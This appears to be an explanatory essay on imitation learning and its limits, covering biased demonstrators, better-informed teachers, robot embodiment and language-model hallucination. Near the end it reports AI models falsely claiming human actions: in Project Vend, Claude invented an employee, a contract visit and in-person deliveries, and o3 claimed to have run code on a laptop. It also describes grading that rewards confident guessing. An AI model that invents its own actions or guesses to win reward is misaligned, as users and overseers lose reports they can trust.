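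The noisily rational model also allows people to settle for less than the best, but it assumes that they consider every option on the list and are always more likely to choose a better one. A satisficing model drops this assumption but requires information about the order in which the person saw the options and how high their standard was. If the person took a dark apartment because they had to move out by Friday, a learner without information about the deadline may infer that they find dark apartments perfectly acceptable.

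### Learning the biases from data

Engineers can try to learn a model of people's biases instead of choosing one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Behavior alone can't separate biases from goals, so the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's goals in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

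The researchers use a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts what the person will do. When the person's goals in some tasks are known, they first train the network to predict the person's actions in those tasks. They then keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards in a new task until its predictions match what the person did there. When no goals are known, they start with a network that plans optimally, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

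The researchers tested 12 kinds of simulated people in random mazes. The table shows how much of the possible reward an optimal planner earned when it pursued the inferred goals. The last column uses an exact planning calculation that assumes optimal behavior, while the other columns use the neural network, which only approximates planning.

| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Learned, some goals known | Learned, no goals known | Exact planner, assumed optimal |
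|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Gives in to temptation without foreseeing it | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Noisily rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either standard model. Assuming optimality failed almost completely when people were noisily rational, which fits the theorem that this assumption tolerates no errors.

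But the exact planner did best for the first three kinds of people, even though it was wrong about two of them. For these people, the network's approximations hurt more than learning their biases helped. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well in such mazes as long as the person eventually reaches the most valuable square, because the learner then knows where to go. That assumption would not help with the tourist, who usually ends up at the wrong place.

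When no goals were known, the learner also needed to start from the assumption that people are close to optimal. Without that starting point, the average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, as one would expect from a learner that can't tell a goal from its opposite.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without modeling how people plan. They train a network to predict rewards from behavior, using examples of behavior paired with the true rewards. One part of the network summarizes what a person did, and another uses the summary to predict the reward for each situation. The behavior doesn't need to be an attempt at the task, so a gesture toward the right object can also work.

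If the network minimizes squared error and has enough data, it learns the average reward among people who behaved in the same way. If 70 of the 100 tourists who walked to the kiosk value the market at 5 and the other 30 value it at 1, the network will predict 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 for the market. This prediction accounts for the tourists' short-sightedness, even though the network was given no description of it.

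Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under standard assumptions, no method can do better on average than theirs from the same behavior. Their method came close to the maximum score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues and inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations in simulated robot tasks. These results suggest that much of the earlier trouble came from the approximate planner.

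The method depends on people behaving the same way in training and in use. If the next group of tourists plans further ahead, those who walk to the kiosk probably prefer it, and 3.8 is too high for the market. The method also needs examples with known rewards. Researchers can get them by assigning goals, such as landing a spacecraft on a particular pad, but people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals. To use the evenings of a student who keeps putting off an essay as training data, someone would first have to decide how much she really wants to finish it.

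## Learners that see less than their teacher or have a different body

A demonstrator who performs a task well can still be a bad model to copy, because they have information or abilities that the learner lacks. Engineers often create this mismatch on purpose. Reinforcement learning from camera images is slow, so they first train a program in simulation that receives the exact position of every object. This program then teaches a learner that has only a camera. The extra information makes the teacher quick to train and very good at the task, but it can make the teacher's actions useless to the learner.

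### The door the teacher never opens

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called "poisoned doors". Suppose there are four doors. The first has a lock with a fixed code, and opening it earns 1 point. The other three have no lock. In each round, one of these three, chosen at random, earns 2 points, and opening either of the others loses 2 points.

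The teacher knows which door is good, so it opens that door and earns 2 units every time. The learner lacks this information. In the demonstrations, the teacher opens each of the three unlocked doors a third of the time, so a perfect clone does the same. Its expected reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67. With N doors in total, it is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or −1.56 for ten doors.

Entering the code and taking the 1 unit would be much better, but the teacher never opens the locked door, so the clone never does either. Practicing afterward doesn't help the clone much, because it hardly ever tries the locked door and would have to guess the whole code before earning anything.

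### Averaging over what the learner can't see

The same thing happens whenever the teacher relies on hidden information. Let o be what the learner observes and s the full situation, including the hidden part. Many situations can look the same to the learner, and P(s | o) is the probability of each of them given o. For one observation, behavior cloning maximizes

Σₛ P(s | o) Σₐ π_teacher(a | s) log π(a | o)

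The learner's policy π(a | o) is the same for every s, so we can add up the situations first:

Σₐ π_average(a | o) log π(a | o), where π_average(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) π_teacher(a | s)

This has the same form as the hand sanitizer example, with the average in place of the recorded frequencies, so the best-scoring policy is π_average. Weihs and colleagues prove this, as do Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*.

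The clone learns the teacher's average behaviour across situations that look alike to the clone, so it never learns an action that the teacher takes in none of them. Looking around is often such an action, because a teacher that already has the information gains nothing by looking.

Warrington and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a goal and a hazard. The learner can't see which is which until it presses a button. Each action loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20 and hitting the hazard loses 100. The teacher walks straight to the goal and earns 6 points. The clone walks straight to one of the two without pressing the button and averages −54, the expected score if it takes seven actions and meets the hazard half the time. Pressing the button first would have earned 2 points. In another grid, the teacher crosses a frozen lake because it has the location of the weak ice. The clone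 crosses too and averages −26.6, although walking around the lake would have earned 4.

The clone can also waste time where there is no danger. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, a learner starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. Say each end is ten squares away and the learner can see one square ahead. It could walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But if the learner wanders at random during training while the teacher labels the right direction at each step, half the labels are left and half are right until an end comes into view. The clone therefore picks each step at random until then, and needs 91 steps on average.

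A diffusion policy kept the robot from driving into the crate, but it would not solve the problem at the doors, because it could commit to one door but would still choose it at random.

Warrington and colleagues simulated driving on a street where a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of all trials. The teacher is given the child's position and slows down only when there is a child. A learner with a camera can't tell the two cases apart until the child appears, when it may be too late to stop. A careful driver would slow down every time, but the teacher never does this when there is no child, so learners that copied the teacher often hit the child.

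A language model can also be misled by a teacher that sees more than it does, such as a copy of itself that is given the solution. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) reports that such a teacher favors words that make sense only when the solution is already known, which can lead the learner to take shortcuts instead of reasoning step by step.

### Following the teacher only where it helps

Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, short for "adaptive insubordination", which copies the teacher in some situations and relies on rewards in others. It trains an extra network purely to imitate the teacher from the learner's observations. Where this network fails to predict the teacher, the teacher is probably using hidden information. The training loss in each situation is

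w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement learning loss, with w = exp(−α × D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's policy and the extra network's, and α sets how quickly trust falls as they diverge. In front of the four doors, the network gives the teacher's choice a probability of one third, so D = log 3, or about 1.1. With α = 5, imitation gets a weight of only 0.4%.

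In the door task, ADVISOR reached the best possible reward of 1, while imitation alone scored −0.59, close to what the formula predicts for four doors. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, so the code was apparently too hard to guess. ADVISOR probably learned the code from the teacher, since it never changes and is easy to copy.

The gains were smaller in simulated homes. When the robot had the coordinates of its destination, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the robot had to search for an object, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time and imitation 13.6%, but reinforcement learning did slightly better, at 31.6%. ADVISOR learned faster, and after a tenth of the training its success rate was twice that of reinforcement learning.

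One weakness of ADVISOR is that it gives imitation a high weight wherever the teacher is predictable, even where the teacher's advice is bad. Suppose the child runs out in only one trial in 100. The extra network then predicts with 99% confidence that the teacher will keep driving fast. With α = 5, imitation gets a weight of 95% in the trials without a child, although slowing down may still be the right choice.

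### Changing the teacher

Another option is to make the teacher demonstrate things the learner can do. Warrington and colleagues adjust the teacher so that a learner copying it would earn more reward, train the learner to copy the adjusted teacher, and repeat. The teacher gradually learns to press the button, although it doesn't need to. In both grids, the learner reached the best reward possible with its limited view, and in the driving simulator it avoided collisions.

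In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a teacher "impossibly good" if it earns more reward than any policy limited to the learner's information could. The learner can't match such a teacher, but it can still aim for the best policy available to it. They give conditions that a teacher must meet for its advice alone to lead the learner to that policy. For other teachers, they propose ELF Distillation, which also uses rewards from the environment, and report that it outperformed several strong alternatives in grid worlds and 3D games.

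*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), a newer method, keeps hidden information out of the teacher's decisions while the teacher is still learning the task. It trains two networks, one to summarize what the teacher observes and one to summarize what the learner observes. The two summaries have to match when they describe the same situation and differ when they don't. Information that only the teacher has can't appear in both summaries, so training tends to remove it. Training alternates between improving the summaries and having the teacher practice the task using only its own summary. The learner then uses the teacher's policy with its own summary.

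The table shows how often learners succeeded in three simulated tasks. In the first, only the teacher has information about which corner of a grid is the goal. In the second, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, but the learner has to turn to see them. The third involves collecting objects in a 3D room.

| Training method | Hidden corner | Turning to look | Collecting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
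| Behavior cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for agreeing with the teacher | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Penalizing the teacher for actions the learner can't predict | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In the first two tasks, learning without a teacher worked better than learning from one that saw more than the learner. DAgger hardly helped when the learner had to turn, because its advice comes from the same teacher, which never needs to turn. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the teacher's observations, all the older methods matched or nearly matched the teacher. This is strong evidence that the hidden information caused the failures.

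A separate network used to check the teacher's summaries could read the teacher's position from them every time, but it guessed the goal corner correctly only 25.4% of the time, about what chance would give with four corners. The summaries left out the hidden information only because the reward could not influence them. When it could, that information came back, and success in the turning task fell to 18%.

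A less capable teacher can therefore be the better choice. *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) trained robots to find as many objects of a given kind as possible in simulated homes. One teacher had the location of every object and found all of them within 2,000 steps. The other had to judge rooms it hadn't entered by what it could see through doorways and what such rooms usually contain, and it found 98%. The robots that copied the first teacher found 65.5% of the objects, and those that copied the second found 72.7%. The difference was larger with 400 steps, at 45.0% and 58.0%. The paper points out that the teachers also planned in different ways, so hidden information may not explain the whole difference.

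Most of these fixes need a reward function or a teacher that engineers can retrain, so they don't apply directly to recordings of people. But engineers can limit what a human teacher sees. Someone who steers a robot using only its camera image has to turn the camera to look behind a box, so the recording includes the camera movement the robot needs to learn.

A training method can also use hidden information to grade the learner's actions instead of choosing them. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) does this for robots that have to look around. In the grid with the button, going straight to one of the two places earns 6 points if the goal is there and −114 if the hazard is, so its average grade is −54. Pressing the button first earns 2 points in either case. Averaging the grades therefore favors the button, which averaging the teacher's choices never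 does. The method has to calculate the grades as if the learner will continue with its own limited view. If it assumed that the learner would have full information from the next step on, pressing the button would seem to waste two actions. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a range of methods between copying a better-informed teacher and reinforcement learning without the hidden information.

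### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A learner that remembers its own actions can draw false conclusions from them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is, so they open the box containing it in every recording. A sequence model, which predicts each step from all the earlier ones, learns this pattern. When it has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half.

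Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The model treats its own guess as if someone with the hidden information had made it. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome, the model in effect calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The correct formula includes the factor P(a | θ) only if the person who chose the action knew θ, so it omits the factor when the model chose the action without knowing θ.

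The mistake can lead a model to treat a failure as evidence that it chose well. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This should divide the odds of arm 3 being best, against any other arm, by three, since the best arm fails 25% of the time and the others 75%. But the model also mistakenly multiplies the odds by six, because a demonstrator is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. The loss therefore doubles the model's odds in favor of arm 3.

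The deluded model settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. With the correct formula, the model pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds in each of the three runs.

The same can happen in a conversation. If a language model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may later treat its own sentence as evidence about the menu. The effect is small when other observations reveal the hidden fact, for instance when the text includes the menu.

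To prevent delusions, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training and have the demonstrator say what they would have done at each step. The model learns to predict the demonstrator's choice, but its own choice goes into the record. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger deals with errors that a perfect copy of the demonstrator would not make, whereas a delusion remains even if the model predicts the demonstrator perfectly.

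Fixed recordings generally can't provide this training. If the demonstrator opened the right box and the model opens the left one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the left box doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different place that day. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021 and argued that a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

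The averaging remains even after the delusion is removed. The model can find the slot machine's best arm because each guess is informative and a wrong one loses little, but at the poisoned doors the first wrong guess already loses 2 units.

### When the robot can't move like a person

Even if the learner has all the teacher's information, it may have a different body. Someone then has to decide which robot movement counts as the same as the person's. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Suppose a person whose arm has two 30 cm segments straightens it to reach a cup 60 cm away. A robot with two 40 cm segments that copies the joint angles will reach 80 cm and knock over the cup. If the robot copies the hand's position instead, it has to bend its elbow to about 97 degrees, and the elbow may hit something that the person's straight arm avoided. The right choice depends on whether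 the task requires particular joint angles, as in dance, or a particular result, such as keeping a tray level.

The robot may also be too slow. A person who moves their hand 30 cm in 0.3 seconds averages 1 m/s. A robot arm limited to 0.5 m/s covers at most 15 cm in that time. If it tries to copy the motion, it falls behind and reaches positions that no demonstration covered, so its errors compound.

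Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, estimate whether a robot could follow each demonstrated motion. People demonstrate the task with a hand-held device that has two fingers like the robot's gripper. This solves part of the correspondence problem, but the recordings contain only positions, not robot commands.

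The researchers therefore first had the robot follow random paths and trained two networks on the results. One predicts which command would move the robot from one position to the next, and the other predicts where the robot would end up after a command. For each step of a demonstration, the first network supplies the command and the second predicts its result. The feasibility of the step is the average, over three coordinates of position and three of rotation, of

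exp(−|predicted − demonstrated| / σ)

where σ sets how much error is acceptable. A perfect match scores 1. If σ is 1 cm and the robot would end up 2 cm short in one direction but match the other five coordinates, the score is 0.86.

Takahashi and colleagues use the scores to give the demonstrator feedback and to filter the training data. During the demonstration, the handle vibrates when a motion is hard for the robot, and afterward a screen shows the path colored by feasibility. In training, they leave out steps that score below 0.7 and any recording with ten or more such steps in a row.

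Fifteen people demonstrated how to move a thin peg between two vials around an obstacle, and how to trace a circle five times. The robot's success rates were:

| Feedback to the demonstrator | Moving the peg | Tracing the circle |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no filtering in training | 0% | 26.7% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Most of the improvement came from people changing how they moved. With both kinds of feedback but no filtering, the robot still succeeded 88% of the time in each task. Filtering mattered more when the robot learned from only the first half of each person's recordings, before people had fully adapted. In that case it raised success from 32% to 76% with the peg and from 36% to 64% with the circle. Everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so practice may also explain part of the improvement.

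In the peg task, people who got only vibration made the most feasible motions, but their motions also varied more from one attempt to the next. Takahashi and colleagues think this variation is why the robot did worse with vibration than with the screen.

Feasibility is easier to measure than quality because the data come from the robot's own movements, without anyone judging the demonstrations. But a feasible motion can still be a bad one. If someone slowly lowers the peg next to the vial, every step may score close to 1 for feasibility.

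Ordinary videos of people's hands could provide far more demonstrations, but they are harder to use because they contain no robot commands, and software has to work out the hand's position and decide how five fingers correspond to a gripper. Takahashi and colleagues mention an earlier system that converted camera recordings of hands into motions of a simulated robot hand. Nobody can ask the people in an existing video to move more slowly, so using these videos depends more on filtering. The experiment with the peg and the circle did not test filtering on demonstrations given without feedback.

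Video also doesn't record what people feel with their hands. Someone who picks up milk cartons grips the full ones firmly and the empty ones lightly, but the cartons look the same on camera. A robot trained on such a video to minimize squared error would grip every carton with the average force. It might drop the full ones and crush the empty ones, even if its hand were identical to the person's.

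## Language models taught to answer as a human would

Developers often begin teaching a language model to answer questions with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavior cloning on example answers. The people who write these examples answer from memory or look things up, but they rarely record how they knew the answer. The model learns to produce the same kind of answer whether or not it has the same information.

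A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Some hallucinations repeat popular misconceptions, but training on examples that are all true can also teach a model to make things up.

### Learning to guess and to withhold

In his 2023 talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued that behavior cloning is not enough to prevent hallucinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) spells out the argument.

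Suppose one of the training questions is "In what year did the village school open?" and the writer answers "It opened in 1874." If the model saw the date in pretraining, the example teaches it to retrieve what it has learned. Otherwise, the model can memorize the date, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions, or it can generalize from the example, as developers want models to do, and learn to make up a plausible year whenever someone asks for one.

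The training objective rewards guessing. Suppose the model has narrowed the date down to ten equally likely years, including 1874, the writer's answer. If it divides its probability evenly among them, 1874 gets 10% and the example scores log 0.1 = −2.3. If it gives half of its probability to "I don't know", 1874 gets only 5% and the score falls to −3.0. The best-scoring model therefore always names a year in the same confident tone as the writer, and is wrong nine times out of ten.

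Examples of people admitting ignorance are not enough to teach a model when to do so, because the model lacks different facts than the writers do. Suppose writers decline to answer 20% of questions, and nothing in a question shows whether they will decline it. A model that imitates them perfectly also declines 20% of the time, whether or not it could have answered. If it has learned the answers to 50 out of 100 questions, it withholds 10 good answers and makes 40 guesses. The result should be somewhat better in practice, because obscure facts tend to be missing from both people's memories and the model's training text.

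Choosing the most likely answer, which helped the chess models, would solve this if the model compared complete answers. Each of the ten years now has a probability of 8%, so "I don't know", at 20%, is the most likely complete answer. But language models usually choose one word at a time. If every answer with a date begins "It opened in", that opening has a probability of 80%, so the model writes it and then has to give a year.

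Goldberg concludes that models need reinforcement learning for questions they must answer from memory. During this training, the model proposes its own answers, and inventing them gets low scores because most invented answers are wrong. The argument doesn't apply to creative writing, or to tasks such as summarizing a given text, where the model has the same information as the person who wrote the example answer.

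In a comment on the essay, a reader objected by pointing out that, in the InstructGPT experiments, the model that had learned only from examples hallucinated less than both the original GPT-3 and the versions trained with reinforcement learning. However, those figures come from tasks like summarization, so they don't test the argument about answering from memory.

### Training on facts the model lacks

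Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when example answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, factual questions such as where a town is or who founded a company. For each question they collected 170 answers, using ten sets of worked examples as prompts. They classified a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which happened for 36% of the facts.

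The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, but did a lot of harm if they continued for 50 passes through the data. With only unknown facts in the training data, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the original model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

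A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Replacing a tenth of the training set with unknown facts therefore lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points once the model has fitted everything. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

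Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers that have no basis in what it learned before. But the models in this comparison answered every question, so the test couldn't show whether they had become more likely to guess. It showed that the model lost accuracy on facts it had already learned, which a habit of guessing when it lacks information would not obviously cause.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a different explanation, that new facts damage the storage of similar old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

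To separate the two explanations, the researchers taught the model invented facts about places. Some places had names that sound like real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. If the training mainly taught a habit of guessing, both kinds should cause similar amounts of forgetting. Instead, the city-like names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while the codes caused almost none, even with a million facts.

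This is good evidence that similar memories interfere with each other. It doesn't fully rule out a learned habit of guessing, because a model might learn to guess about places with codes for names without doing the same for ordinary cities. The experiment also covers only part of Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer the question correctly, whereas Schulman is also concerned about questions it could never answer.

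Newly learned facts can also appear in unrelated answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which a model became more likely to produce names it had just learned as answers, even in irrelevant contexts.

Hallucination can begin before any fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models on artificial biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. As soon as the models began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never encountered. This fits Schulman's argument if we apply it to pretraining, which is also behavior cloning. The biographies always stated the birth date, so the models had no examples of leaving it out. But the models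 were less confident about new people than about familiar ones, a difference that later training can use.

### How training shapes a wrong answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the learned habit more directly. They suggest that a model reduces its training loss on unfamiliar questions by learning one "blind guess" for all of them:

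minimize over P: sum of loss(P, example answer) over all unfamiliar examples

P is a single set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the question. In behavior cloning, the best P matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples, as in the hand sanitizer example.

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one model's training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other's, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training data. On familiar questions, both models favored the correct letter.

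They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it was wrong more often as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions at random, and how often it declined to answer was unrelated to how familiar the question was. This matches Schulman's prediction for writers whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's.

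*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) tested a more realistic mismatch, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Many developers train small models this way because it is cheap. The larger model can use information that the small one lacks, like a robot's teacher that has access to the location of every object.

Wee and Baghdadi put trivia questions to two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and replaced each model's wrong answers with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on either its own edited answers or the larger model's. Training on the larger model's answers led to 125% more wrong answers on average than training on its own. The table shows the results on 17,524 new questions after five passes through the training data.

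| The small model learned from | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 |
| The larger model's answers | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 |

The small model also gave 861 more right answers after learning from the larger model's answers, so it had been withholding some answers when it learned from its own. Part of the increase in wrong answers is probably because the larger model's data contained fewer examples of "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' random assignment is the cleaner test because it kept the number of those examples the same.

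### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist mostly because of how developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They accept that hallucinations begin in pretraining, and prove that this can happen even if the training text contains no errors. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share that occur only once in the text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, a model whose probabilities fit the text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but be bad at predicting text.

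Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most tests don't reward declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could rate it below an answer containing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the model that has narrowed the school's opening to ten possible years gets 0.1 points on average for guessing and nothing for declining. A model that guesses will then outscore an otherwise identical one that declines.

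Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it has to be, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so guessing one of the ten years would lose 2.6 points on average.

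Their paper doesn't test whether changing the benchmarks would change the models that developers release. But Kang and colleagues had already shown that the incentive works in training. They gave models 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, since guessing could only do better. When it earned 0, they increasingly declined. In that case, answering pays only if

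2p − 3(1 − p) > 0

or, in other words, if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

This weakens Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning as a remedy. Rewarding correct final answers without penalizing mistakes encourages guessing, just as imitation does. Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on how the reward for a wrong answer compares with the reward for admitting ignorance.

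Language models can hallucinate even when they have the relevant information. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek to choose between two similar scientists. Each description fitted both scientists except for one fact, which ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

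Hu and colleagues attribute this to strong associations in the training text. One of their examples is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do for such a short distance, even though the car has to be there. The tests show that matching the training data to what a model has learned can't remove every false answer, but they don't measure how often a model would have declined to answer, because they forced a choice between two options.

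### Claims that are true only of people

People write sentences such as "I tried this recipe last weekend" or "I ran the code on my machine". Many of these are true when a person writes them but false when a language model produces them. Giving the model more facts about the world would not remove this mismatch, because it comes from differences in what the writer and the model are and can do.

For example, in the 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the products, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people restocked the shelves.

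On March 31, it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address, to sign a contract in person. The next morning it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security told it the episode was an April Fools' joke.

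The model's instructions described it as "a digital agent" and explained that people would do the physical work. But they also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name and a home office. Most text about shop owners is about people, who can visit suppliers and wear blazers, so copying such text is a plausible explanation. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode, and notes that the setup was misleading in some ways, such as telling the model it was using email when it was using Slack.

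In April 2025, Transluce, a research organization that studies AI systems, reported 71 transcripts in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. The model has no laptop, but human programmers often make the same claim truthfully.

Besides imitation, reinforcement learning is another possible explanation, because OpenAI used it on a large scale to train o3's written reasoning. A claim to have run the code makes an answer look more trustworthy, so a judge who can't check the claim may reward it. Reinforcement learning explains less well the claims that gain the model nothing. For example, an assistant that reads a report in half a minute is no more useful for saying it needed an afternoon. Such a claim looks more like text written for a human character.

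The two causes can also work together. Imitation can supply a false claim, and training on human preferences can then raise or lower the odds of answers that contain it. Suppose 5% of the imitating model's answers to a programming question mention a laptop. If the reward depends only on whether the code works, and the mention doesn't affect that, the share stays at 5%. If judges give answers with the claim one unit more reward, the InstructGPT formula with λ = 0.5 multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, and the share grows to 28%. A penalty of one unit would instead reduce the share from 5% to 0.7%.

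Transcripts of a finished model can't show how much each training stage contributed. A better test would start with one pretrained model, train several copies with different example answers and rewards, and count the invented actions in each copy's answers. It would also have to vary the instructions, since a prompt that gives a model a job and an office may be enough to produce a human character.

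### Matching the examples to the model

If the problem is that writers know things the model doesn't, developers can change the examples. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know". In a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all questions. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 36 right instead of 43 and 22 wrong instead of 57.

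Longer answers are harder to match to what a model knows because they mix known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) divide each example answer into separate claims. Another model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The other model then rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

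The researchers tested this and other methods on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 by asking it for biographies of 500 people and checking the claims against Wikipedia. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Training examples | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
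| The model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | about 9,800 |
| The model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | about 5,000 |
| Human answers without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Human answers without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

Training the model on its own answers didn't help, because those answers already contained hallucinations. Removing claims that the model could not recall eliminated more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. The refusals were mostly about people whose biographies the ordinary model got wrong. Removing improbable claims eliminated fewer unsupported claims but almost no supported ones, so it may be the better choice where a refusal is nearly as bad as a mistake.

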